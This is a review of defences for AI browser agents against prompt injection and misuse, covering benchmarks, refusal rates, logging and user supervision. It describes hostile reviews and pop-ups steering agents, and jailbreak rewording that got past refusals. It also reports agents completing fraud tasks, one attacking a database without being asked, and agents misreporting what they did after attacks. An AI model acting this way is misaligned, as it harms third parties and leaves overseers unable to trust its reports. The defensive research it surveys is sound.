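Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. The models picked exactly the right set in 96% to 99% of the tasks. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa to a wishlist, but the model gave the agent permission to add it to the shopping cart.

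The researchers also ran 12 scripted attacks on GitLab that simulated an attacker with full control of the agent. The policies allowed the agent only to read and write issues, GitLab's pages for reporting and discussing problems. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, including attempts to delete projects and to register the attacker's key.

This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but every attack required an action that the policies ruled out. CELLMATE doesn't examine what the agent writes in a permitted comment or track where the text came from, so an attacker could still have used a comment to leak private information.

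CELLMATE slowed a series of page loads by 7% to 15%, which is minor compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent completes under these limits. Some users would notice the limits, because CELLMATE grants no access unless the request names a website. It would accept "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but refuse "purchase a coffee maker".

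### Prismata: limits without the website's help

In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) try to limit both what the agent sees and what it does without requiring the website's cooperation. Their system filters each page before the agent reads it and decides which buttons, links and form fields the task requires the agent to use. But software has to read the page to make these decisions, and the page may contain the attack.

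Prismata avoids much of this problem by using the structure of web pages, in which elements sit inside other elements. To judge an "Add to cart" button, a model is given only the user's task, the button and the elements that enclose it. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision because it isn't in the model's input.

Strangers' text sometimes encloses a button or appears in the button itself. Prismata therefore also reads the enclosing elements from the outside in, one layer at a time. If it reaches a section labelled "Reviews", it marks everything inside as untrusted before reading further. It then removes that content from the agent's view or, if the task needs it, lets the agent read it but not click anything there. Ordinary code enforces these decisions.

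To check whether real pages suit this method, Villa and Tan used language models to label 5,664 of them. Of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content, only 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in. About 0.1% did so without a heading or other warning sign that Prismata could have detected in time.

They then tested Prismata with an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. They added hostile pop-ups to the benchmark.

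| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The last row shows that when there was no attack, Prismata reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in nine. The agent completed only three tasks in ten without Prismata, so the effect on a more capable agent might be quite different.

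Pop-ups are also a favourable test for Prismata, because hardly any task needs an advertisement and the software can remove it. Reviews are harder when the user has asked for the best-reviewed product, because the agent has to read them to do the task. Prismata therefore isn't designed to stop a fake review from influencing which product the agent chooses.

The filtering also needs many extra model requests. In a comparison on 20 tasks, the estimated cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused earlier decisions where it could. The total time spent on model requests was about two and a half times as long, but the user's wait may not grow as much because Prismata runs some requests in parallel.

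### SPIDES: limits on the flow of data

One way to limit data flow is to restore the browser's barrier between sites. Wang and colleagues, who benchmarked how often agents carry private data across that barrier, built a defence called SOPGuard. It labels what the agent reads with its origin and attaches the same label to anything the agent writes from it. If the agent is about to write this data into a page from a different origin, SOPGuard prompts the user first. It reduced violations on the researchers' own benchmark to zero, slowed the browser by 2% to 6%, and made no statistically significant difference to how well the agent did its tasks.

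In the kettle task, however, SOPGuard would interrupt the user with a prompt about saving a shop's price in the document, even though the user asked for this. It also wouldn't intervene if a hostile review led the agent to post the user's delivery address in a public comment on the same shop's site, because the address would stay within the shop's origin.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed labels, which record whether a stranger could have written each piece of content and which sites may receive it. The website's operator supplies these labels in the page's code. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

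SPIDES initially replaces untrusted or private content with placeholders, so the agent can see that a review exists, for example, but not what it says. The agent can send the hidden text to a helper model that has no tools and receive the result as another placeholder. Willison proposed this division of work in 2023. The agent can also reveal the text to itself, but SPIDES treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by that text.

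The main rules for the agent's actions are as follows:

- On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, the agent may click or submit a form only if no untrusted content could have influenced the action.
- On an untrusted site, it may do so if that condition holds or if the site is allowed to receive the data involved. The same rule covers typing without submitting, on any site.
- If an action breaks these rules, the user has to approve it.

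Suppose the two shops and the document editor are all on the user's trusted list and have labelled their pages. The shops' own prices are trusted and public, so the agent reads them normally. The reviews and the private text already in the document appear as placeholders. The agent types the two prices into the document and clicks to save it, without needing approval. A hostile instruction in a review never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

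If the user also wants to know what reviewers think, the helper model can summarise the hidden reviews, and the agent can place the summary in the document without reading it. But if the agent reveals the reviews to decide which kettle to recommend, the user must approve every later click on the shops' sites or in the editor.

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In 22 of the tasks, data has to pass between sites. For most of the attacks, the researchers simulated the worst case by replacing the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wanted once the attacker's instruction had reached the model. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, whereas 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

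The effect on completed tasks also varied by model. The rates in this table combine the paper's separate results for two kinds of task.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES because SPIDES hid some of the passwords and phishing messages that had led safety filters to block its responses. This gain had little to do with attacks, so the results for the first three models are a better guide to how the restrictions affect task completion.

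The perfect security result also assumes that the user judges every approval request correctly. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. In the attack tests, the researchers refused every request that the attacker had influenced, while in the ordinary tasks they approved everything. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that real users are much less discerning. SPIDES leaves fewer decisions to the user, but an attacker could still succeed through the ones that remain.

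Those approvals are needed partly because the protection is stronger. Zverev and colleagues also added enough approvals to SOPGuard to match SPIDES's guarantees. When the user could give at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than this version of SOPGuard with every model. SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

SPIDES protects less well than SOPGuard against some leaks that involve no attacker. If no untrusted content could have influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it send private data to any site, assuming that the user wanted this. SPIDES would not then stop the agent from putting a medical detail in the wrong form. If the form was on another site, SOPGuard would at least ask the user first.

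### Permission manifests published by websites

A website could also publish its own rules for agents. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json. They modelled it on robots.txt, the file websites have long used to ask search engines' crawlers to skip certain pages.

The new file can set rules for particular parts of a page, such as limiting an agent to ten clicks of the "Post" button an hour or requiring a person's approval before it follows a link. It can also include guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users, and point agents to an API that the site prefers them to use.

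The software that controls the agent's browser can enforce the rules about buttons and links by checking the file before each click. The guidelines in ordinary language work only if the model follows them. An agent's developer can also ignore the whole file, which Marro and colleagues call "non-enforceable by design". They built software to read and generate these files, but did not test how the files affect attacks or task completion.

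Manifests would mostly protect websites from agents, and users would benefit only where their interests match the website's. For example, a shop that wants to avoid disputed orders might require a person to confirm each purchase. But a hostile site can publish a manifest too, and could plant instructions in its guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted. Developers would also be wise to let a manifest narrow an agent's access but never widen it.

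### Why narrow limits are hard to set

Often nobody knows what a task needs until the agent has started it. A user who wants the cheapest kettle from any shop hasn't said which shop to use, and the chosen shop may send the buyer to another company's payment page. The task may fail if the software fixes the list of allowed sites at the start, but if the list can grow, an attacker can try to get a site added.

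Chrome lets the list grow, but a component that hasn't read the page judges each addition. Google still found the balance hard to set without seeing how people used the agent, so it began with the simpler version. SPIDES depends less on predicting the task because it tightens the limits based on what the agent has read. This helps with open-ended errands, but the user may have to approve more actions as the agent reads more.

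Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand. It covers 51 programming interfaces for projects, while GitLab documents roughly 190 in all. A sitemap may need updating when its site changes. Where it has gaps, the agent has only the protection it had before.

The researchers reply that web developers already maintain similar security files, and that outside groups could help, as volunteers do by maintaining lists for ad blockers. This seems realistic for a bank or a large code-hosting site, but less so for a small courier.

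Prismata has models label each page so that nobody has to write rules, but the models make mistakes. Villa and Tan compared the models' decisions with a human expert's on 20 pages. The most cautious model withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed, and about 1% of the elements it allowed were ones the expert would have withheld. Wrongly withholding an element can stop a task, while a single wrongly allowed button could let an attack through.

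Another objection is that harmful content can appear on a site the task needs. Prismata and SPIDES handle this better than a plain list of sites, because they can hide a review while leaving the price visible. But neither can hide the reviews if the user wants the agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle. SPIDES would ask the user to approve the purchase after the agent had read the reviews. The user would have little reason to refuse, even if the reviews were fake, because they had asked for a kettle.

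Websites may also decline to cooperate. CELLMATE, SPIDES and permission manifests all rely on information that websites are best placed to provide, and Hossen's check has to run on the website's own server. Marro and colleagues expect shops, booking services and government portals to be interested because they benefit when agents can use their sites. They expect less interest from sites that depend on advertising, since those sites may earn nothing from an agent's visit.

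SPIDES can be dangerous when a trusted site labels only some of its untrusted content, because it treats anything unlabelled on that site as trusted. If the user adds a shop to the list of trusted sites before the shop has labelled its reviews, a hostile review goes straight to the agent. Leaving the shop off the list hides the review but also the price, so the agent has to rely on the helper model or reveal the text and accept tighter limits. The user would therefore need to know both whether a shop is honest and how well it labels its pages.

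### Deployed designs and prototypes

Of these designs, only Google's are in products that the public can use, and Google has published the least about how well they work.

| Design | Status | Who sets the limits | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin sets and critic | Deployed; first release had only the read-writable list | Google's software, for each task | Not published |
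| Spark's site and action restrictions | Deployed; method in the remote browser not published | Google | Not published |
| SOPGuard | Prototype in an open-source browser | A fixed rule, with exceptions the user approves | No significant loss |
| CELLMATE | Prototype Chrome extension | Websites or outside groups write policies; a model selects them and the user confirms | Not measured |
| Prismata | Research prototype | Models, for each page | Fell from 29.9% to 26.6% |
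| SPIDES | Research prototype | Websites label content; the user lists trusted sites | From 11 points lower to 9 points higher, depending on the model |
| Permission manifests | Proposal with sample software | Websites | Not measured |

The completion figures come from different agents and test sites, so they can't show which design reduces task completion least. But they suggest that a provider could enforce fairly strict limits and still offer a useful agent. A drop of 5 to 11 percentage points is noticeable, but many people would accept it for an agent that can open their email or bank account. They might not accept it for one that only reads public pages, which is a reason to apply the strictest limits only when the agent is signed in.

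A cloud provider is well placed to adopt these designs because it controls the browser and could add the software for every user at once. CELLMATE works whether or not the agent runs on the same machine as the browser. Prismata and SPIDES would need more work because their prototypes filter only the text version of a page. An agent that also uses screenshots would still see the hostile review unless the software removed it from the image too.

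A provider would also need to limit connected apps, since they can reach the same accounts. Chrome's design sorts the agent's tool calls into reads and writes and checks whether each call is appropriate for the task.

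## Misuse tests, activity records and public documentation

Limiting an agent to what its task needs protects the user, but it doesn't protect anyone else if the task itself is harmful. If someone asks an agent to break into a stranger's account, the task requires access to that account, so the limit doesn't prevent the break-in. Anthropic treats misuse by users as a separate risk from outside attackers and from misbehaviour by the model. This category covers malicious users and careless ones, such as someone who asks the agent to get round a check they find annoying.

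### An outside test of misuse

hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports a test of five agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts, testing card numbers and impersonating a customer. The testers first made each request in plain English. If the agent refused, they reworded the request slightly, and then tried very basic jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its own rules).

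| Agent | Cases counted | Completed | Partly completed | Refused | Cases that needed a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Together the agents completed 81 of 89 cases (91%). Several of them reset another person's password, guessed discount codes or invented missing card details. When a tester asked Comet to find hidden data, it attacked the website's database, although the tester had not suggested doing so.

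hCaptcha described this as a "near-total lack of safeguards". That is a little too strong, since the agents turned down the first request in at least 15 of the 89 cases. But these refusals would hardly have delayed a fraudster, because rewording or a simple trick was usually enough to overcome them.

hCaptcha's published results also have some problems. hCaptcha counts a "missing feature" when an agent failed only because it lacked a necessary tool. It reports three for Claude, but also reports that Claude completed all 18 of its cases. It doesn't identify the websites it used, which matters because an agent might behave differently on an obvious practice site.

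Some of the requests could also have been innocent. Atlas began to cooperate with one password reset after the tester claimed to have approval, which someone helping an elderly parent might truthfully say. hCaptcha wants agents to refuse all password resets for third parties, which would block that person too. hCaptcha reports no comparable tests of harmless requests, so its results don't show how much legitimate use stricter refusals would block.

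hCaptcha sells software that detects browser agents, and its report ends by recommending its own product as the safest approach. It therefore benefits from a finding that the agents' makers can't be trusted to prevent abuse. The excerpts from its test logs are specific enough to take seriously, but a test by someone with nothing to sell would be more convincing.

hCaptcha also predicted that attackers would soon turn the same agents against their own users. The test provides little evidence for this, because obeying a malicious user is a different failure from obeying a malicious web page. Providers train against the two separately, and resistance to prompt injection has improved greatly since. The test also predates ChatGPT Work, Gemini Spark and Muse, so it doesn't show how often they would refuse such requests.

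### OpenAI's refusal figures

OpenAI had published much better results for ChatGPT agent three months earlier. The agent refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling. In all ten manual tests, it also refused to make important decisions about housing, jobs or credit from highly sensitive personal data. With only ten tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

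The agent did worse on high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, refusing 89% of them. The earlier Operator refused 92% with one model and 98% with another, so the new agent failed to refuse about five times as often as the better version of Operator.

OpenAI's and hCaptcha's figures can both be right because they cover different requests. OpenAI tested whether the agent followed OpenAI's own policies on privacy and money. hCaptcha tested requests for acts that harm websites and their customers, such as taking over an account, and kept trying after a refusal.

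OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks, and it responded safely at least 98.7% of the time. On a harder set of conversations modelled on real use, it responded safely to 82.6% of those about non-violent wrongdoing. These tests covered what the model wrote, but an agent can do harm in a browser without writing anything objectionable.

A provider can also act after misuse occurs. OpenAI said it would use automated and human review to find abuse and act against the users responsible. hCaptcha measured only whether the agent carried out the request, so its results don't show how many abusive users OpenAI would later have banned. A cloud provider is well placed to detect abuse because the browser runs on its computers, but a ban may come too late to protect the first victim.

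OpenAI also listed watch mode, which paused the agent when the user stopped watching, as a protection against harmful requests. This is puzzling, since someone committing fraud could keep watching. At most, watch mode would have made it harder to run many fraudulent tasks at once.

### How a website recognises the agent

A website can't see the user's request, but it can tell that a visitor is OpenAI's cloud browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how. The browser attaches a digital signature to its requests, using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, and the check works like this:

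1. OpenAI signs the request with a private key that only it holds.
2. The request carries the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address chatgpt.com.
3. The website fetches OpenAI's public key from chatgpt.com and uses it to check the signature. A forged signature fails the check.

Browsers also send a label, called a user agent, that identifies the browser, but any program can copy one. The AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT that records what developers disclose about their agents, notes that ChatGPT agent could use a label much like Chrome's. The signature is therefore much better evidence of who sent the request.

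Many websites receive their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which checks the signatures. The website's owner then writes a rule to admit or block the agent. These companies still list the cloud browser under the names of discontinued OpenAI products, mostly "ChatGPT Agent" and, in one Cloudflare menu, "ChatGPT Operator". An owner looking for "ChatGPT Work" could easily miss it.

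A website could also apply different rules to different pages, such as a shop that allows the agent on its product pages but not on the page for changing a password. If a website blocks the agent, OpenAI suggests that the user try another website or open the page in their own browser. The block therefore doesn't stop a customer, or a fraudster, who is willing to do the work by hand.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from OpenAI's browser. It doesn't identify the user to the website, and it would be equally valid for a customer checking an order, a thief using a stolen card or an agent misled by a planted review. OpenAI may be able to trace a request to an account if the website reports it, which gives criminals a reason to prefer an unsigned bot.

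Hossen's check at the receiving service depended on the website knowing that an agent was operating the session and what the user had authorised. Signatures could identify the agent but not show what the user had authorised. They could also help a website apply a permission manifest, because it would know which provider's agent was breaking the rules.

Anthropic considers it unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user with the user's permissions, and expects the answer may be a mixture. Its Cowork product already gives each virtual machine a limited token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's access. Most websites have no equivalent for a browser session, so they treat the agent and the account holder as the same person.

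Website owners also need current information about what the agent can do. When OpenAI launched the cloud browser, its instructions for website owners said that the agent could not sign in or complete payments. OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August. Owners who had already admitted the agent, believing it could only read public pages, may now have it using customers' accounts.

### What an employer can see

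An employer usually knows which employee started a task, but may not be able to find out what the agent did. For ChatGPT agent, the compliance logs that companies use for audits and investigations included conversations but not individual actions, such as the agent's use of its virtual computer and its requests to apps. According to the AI Agent Index, the employee could watch a trace of the agent's activity, and so could see more of what the agent did than the company's investigators could.

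ChatGPT Work's records appear to have had a similar gap at launch. *Securing ChatGPT Work* (July 2026), by the security company Harmonic Security, says the logs hold prompts and responses but not files, actions or tool calls. It cites OpenAI's guidance for administrators.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to reconcile some invoices and update the accounting system. The log would record the request and the agent's statement that it had updated twelve records, but not which pages the agent opened or whether it also changed a supplier's bank details. The agent's statement is poor evidence of what it did, since most of Hossen's agents gave misleading reports after an attack.

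OpenAI may have narrowed the gap since July. Its *Compliance API documentation*, revised since October, mentions logs for apps as well as conversations, sign-ins and administrative changes. It doesn't mention the cloud browser, and it refers readers to a separate technical reference for event details. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a company that discovers a problem two months later needs to have saved its own copies.

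OpenAI already keeps more detailed records for the shared agents that teams build in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists logs of each call to a connected app, the start and end of each run, and changes to the agent's memory. At least 99% of events reach the log within 30 minutes. The overview doesn't mention browser clicks, which are harder to log usefully because a click's position means little without a record of the page.

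OpenAI says it keeps no separate, complete record of actions by the agent that works in the user's own Chrome. It stores what becomes part of the task, such as page text, screenshots and tool calls. Keeping less can protect privacy, because a complete record might put screenshots of an employee's medical appointments in a log that colleagues can search. A list of the sites the agent visited and the forms it submitted would be less intrusive, and investigators could still use it to answer most of their questions.

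Isolation can also hide an agent's activity. Many companies install software on their computers that monitors them for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. It couldn't because the virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

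Cowork runs on the employee's computer, where security software can at least detect that a virtual machine is running. A cloud browser runs on the provider's computers, so the employer depends even more on the provider's records.

Better logs would help a company reconstruct an incident, but they might not show that one had happened. Anthropic points out that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. An investigator would need some other reason to suspect a leak.

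Harmonic Security advises companies to collect logs from the services the agent uses, such as Slack, Google Drive or a customer database, and compare them with ChatGPT's logs. This advice is sound, although the same guide also recommends software that inspects the data an agent moves, which is close to Harmonic's own business. Comparing logs works less well for a browser agent than for a connected app, because the service may record the agent's actions as the employee's. A company that runs its own accounting website could avoid this problem by recording which requests carried OpenAI's signature.

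### What the public can check

People outside these companies have to rely mainly on what the providers publish. The AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, is a useful guide to what an outsider could learn about a well-documented product.

| Subject | What the index found |
|---|---|
| Safety tests | A detailed system card; many tests used private data |
| Recognition by websites | Signed requests, publicly explained |
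| User control | The user could pause or stop the agent at any time |
| Sandbox | A hosted "virtual computer" |
| Source code | Closed |
| Compliance with standards | Unsure; probably the same as for ChatGPT |
| Rules for conduct on websites | None found for this agent |
| Known incidents | None found |

The index's sandbox entry cites OpenAI's references to a virtual computer and to "remote browser data" as evidence that browsing took place remotely. These references establish where the browser ran, but not which isolation technology OpenAI used or how it separated one customer from another.

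The finding of no known incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because a victim might never connect a leaked document with something the agent read weeks earlier, and an employer's logs would not have contained the agent's actions.

The index lists one outside tester of the agent, SecureBio, which examined biological risks. OpenAI's system card does not name the cybersecurity organisations that tested the agent for prompt injection, so outsiders can't ask them what they found or whether they had enough time. OpenAI also says it lists only some of its protections against injection, because attackers could adapt to them. Keeping the details of a filter secret may slow attackers, but naming the testers would help them much less than revealing those details.

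Willison complained in May 2026 that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He was praising Anthropic's "fantastic overview" of how it contains Claude. The overview names the isolation technology in each product and describes several attacks that got past Anthropic's defences. Buyers can learn more from those failures than from a general assurance that an agent runs in a secure environment.

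Even so, the article is Anthropic's own account of its systems. Anthropic has released the code for Claude Code's local sandbox, so outside engineers can inspect and run it. A cloud sandbox is harder to verify, because publishing the code wouldn't prove that the provider runs the same version with the same settings. Confirming this would take an auditor with access to the provider's servers.

### Supervision when nobody is watching

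Providers ask users to make up for the remaining uncertainty by supervising the agent. OpenAI tells people who use its cloud browser to check website addresses, sign-in previews and screenshots, and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information.

As with Google's Spark, this advice is hard to reconcile with an agent that keeps working after the user leaves. If the agent misreads a page and enters the wrong information in a form, it may not pause, and a user who is asleep can't stop it.

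OpenAI acknowledges that it asks users to supervise because its safeguards don't eliminate every risk. The company is therefore relying on supervision where its own protections fail. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it might revisit watch mode as other protections developed and as it learned from real use. The current design reserves the user's attention for consequential actions, which protects better against unwanted purchases than against leaks.

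Anthropic is more sceptical of human supervision. It cites approval fatigue, and argues that people find it harder to notice an agent going off course as its work becomes more ambitious, and harder still when several agents work together. It recommends matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent.

By that standard, an agent that works overnight should have the narrowest access, because its user can't oversee it while asleep. Saved sessions widen its access by leaving it signed in to accounts that the task may not need.

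Since 25 August, OpenAI has let members of company workspaces set up tasks that start automatically when a Gmail or Slack message arrives or certain activity occurs on GitHub, so that people don't have to keep checking for updates. But a stranger's email may then both start a task and be the first thing the agent reads. OpenAI leaves the feature off by default in Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces.

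Since September, colleagues in an Enterprise workspace have also been able to maintain a recurring task together, so it doesn't depend on one person. This could improve supervision if the team decides who reads the results. Otherwise, each member may assume someone else has checked them.

Harmonic Security suggests testing every task by hand before scheduling it, and specifying which sources it may use, what it may do and when it should stop. It also advises companies to keep signed-in browser sessions out of scheduled tasks unless someone has formally approved them, and to set alerts for activity outside working hours. A company with a security team can do all this, while a home user can still limit scheduled tasks to those that need only public pages, and watch any task that uses a signed-in account.
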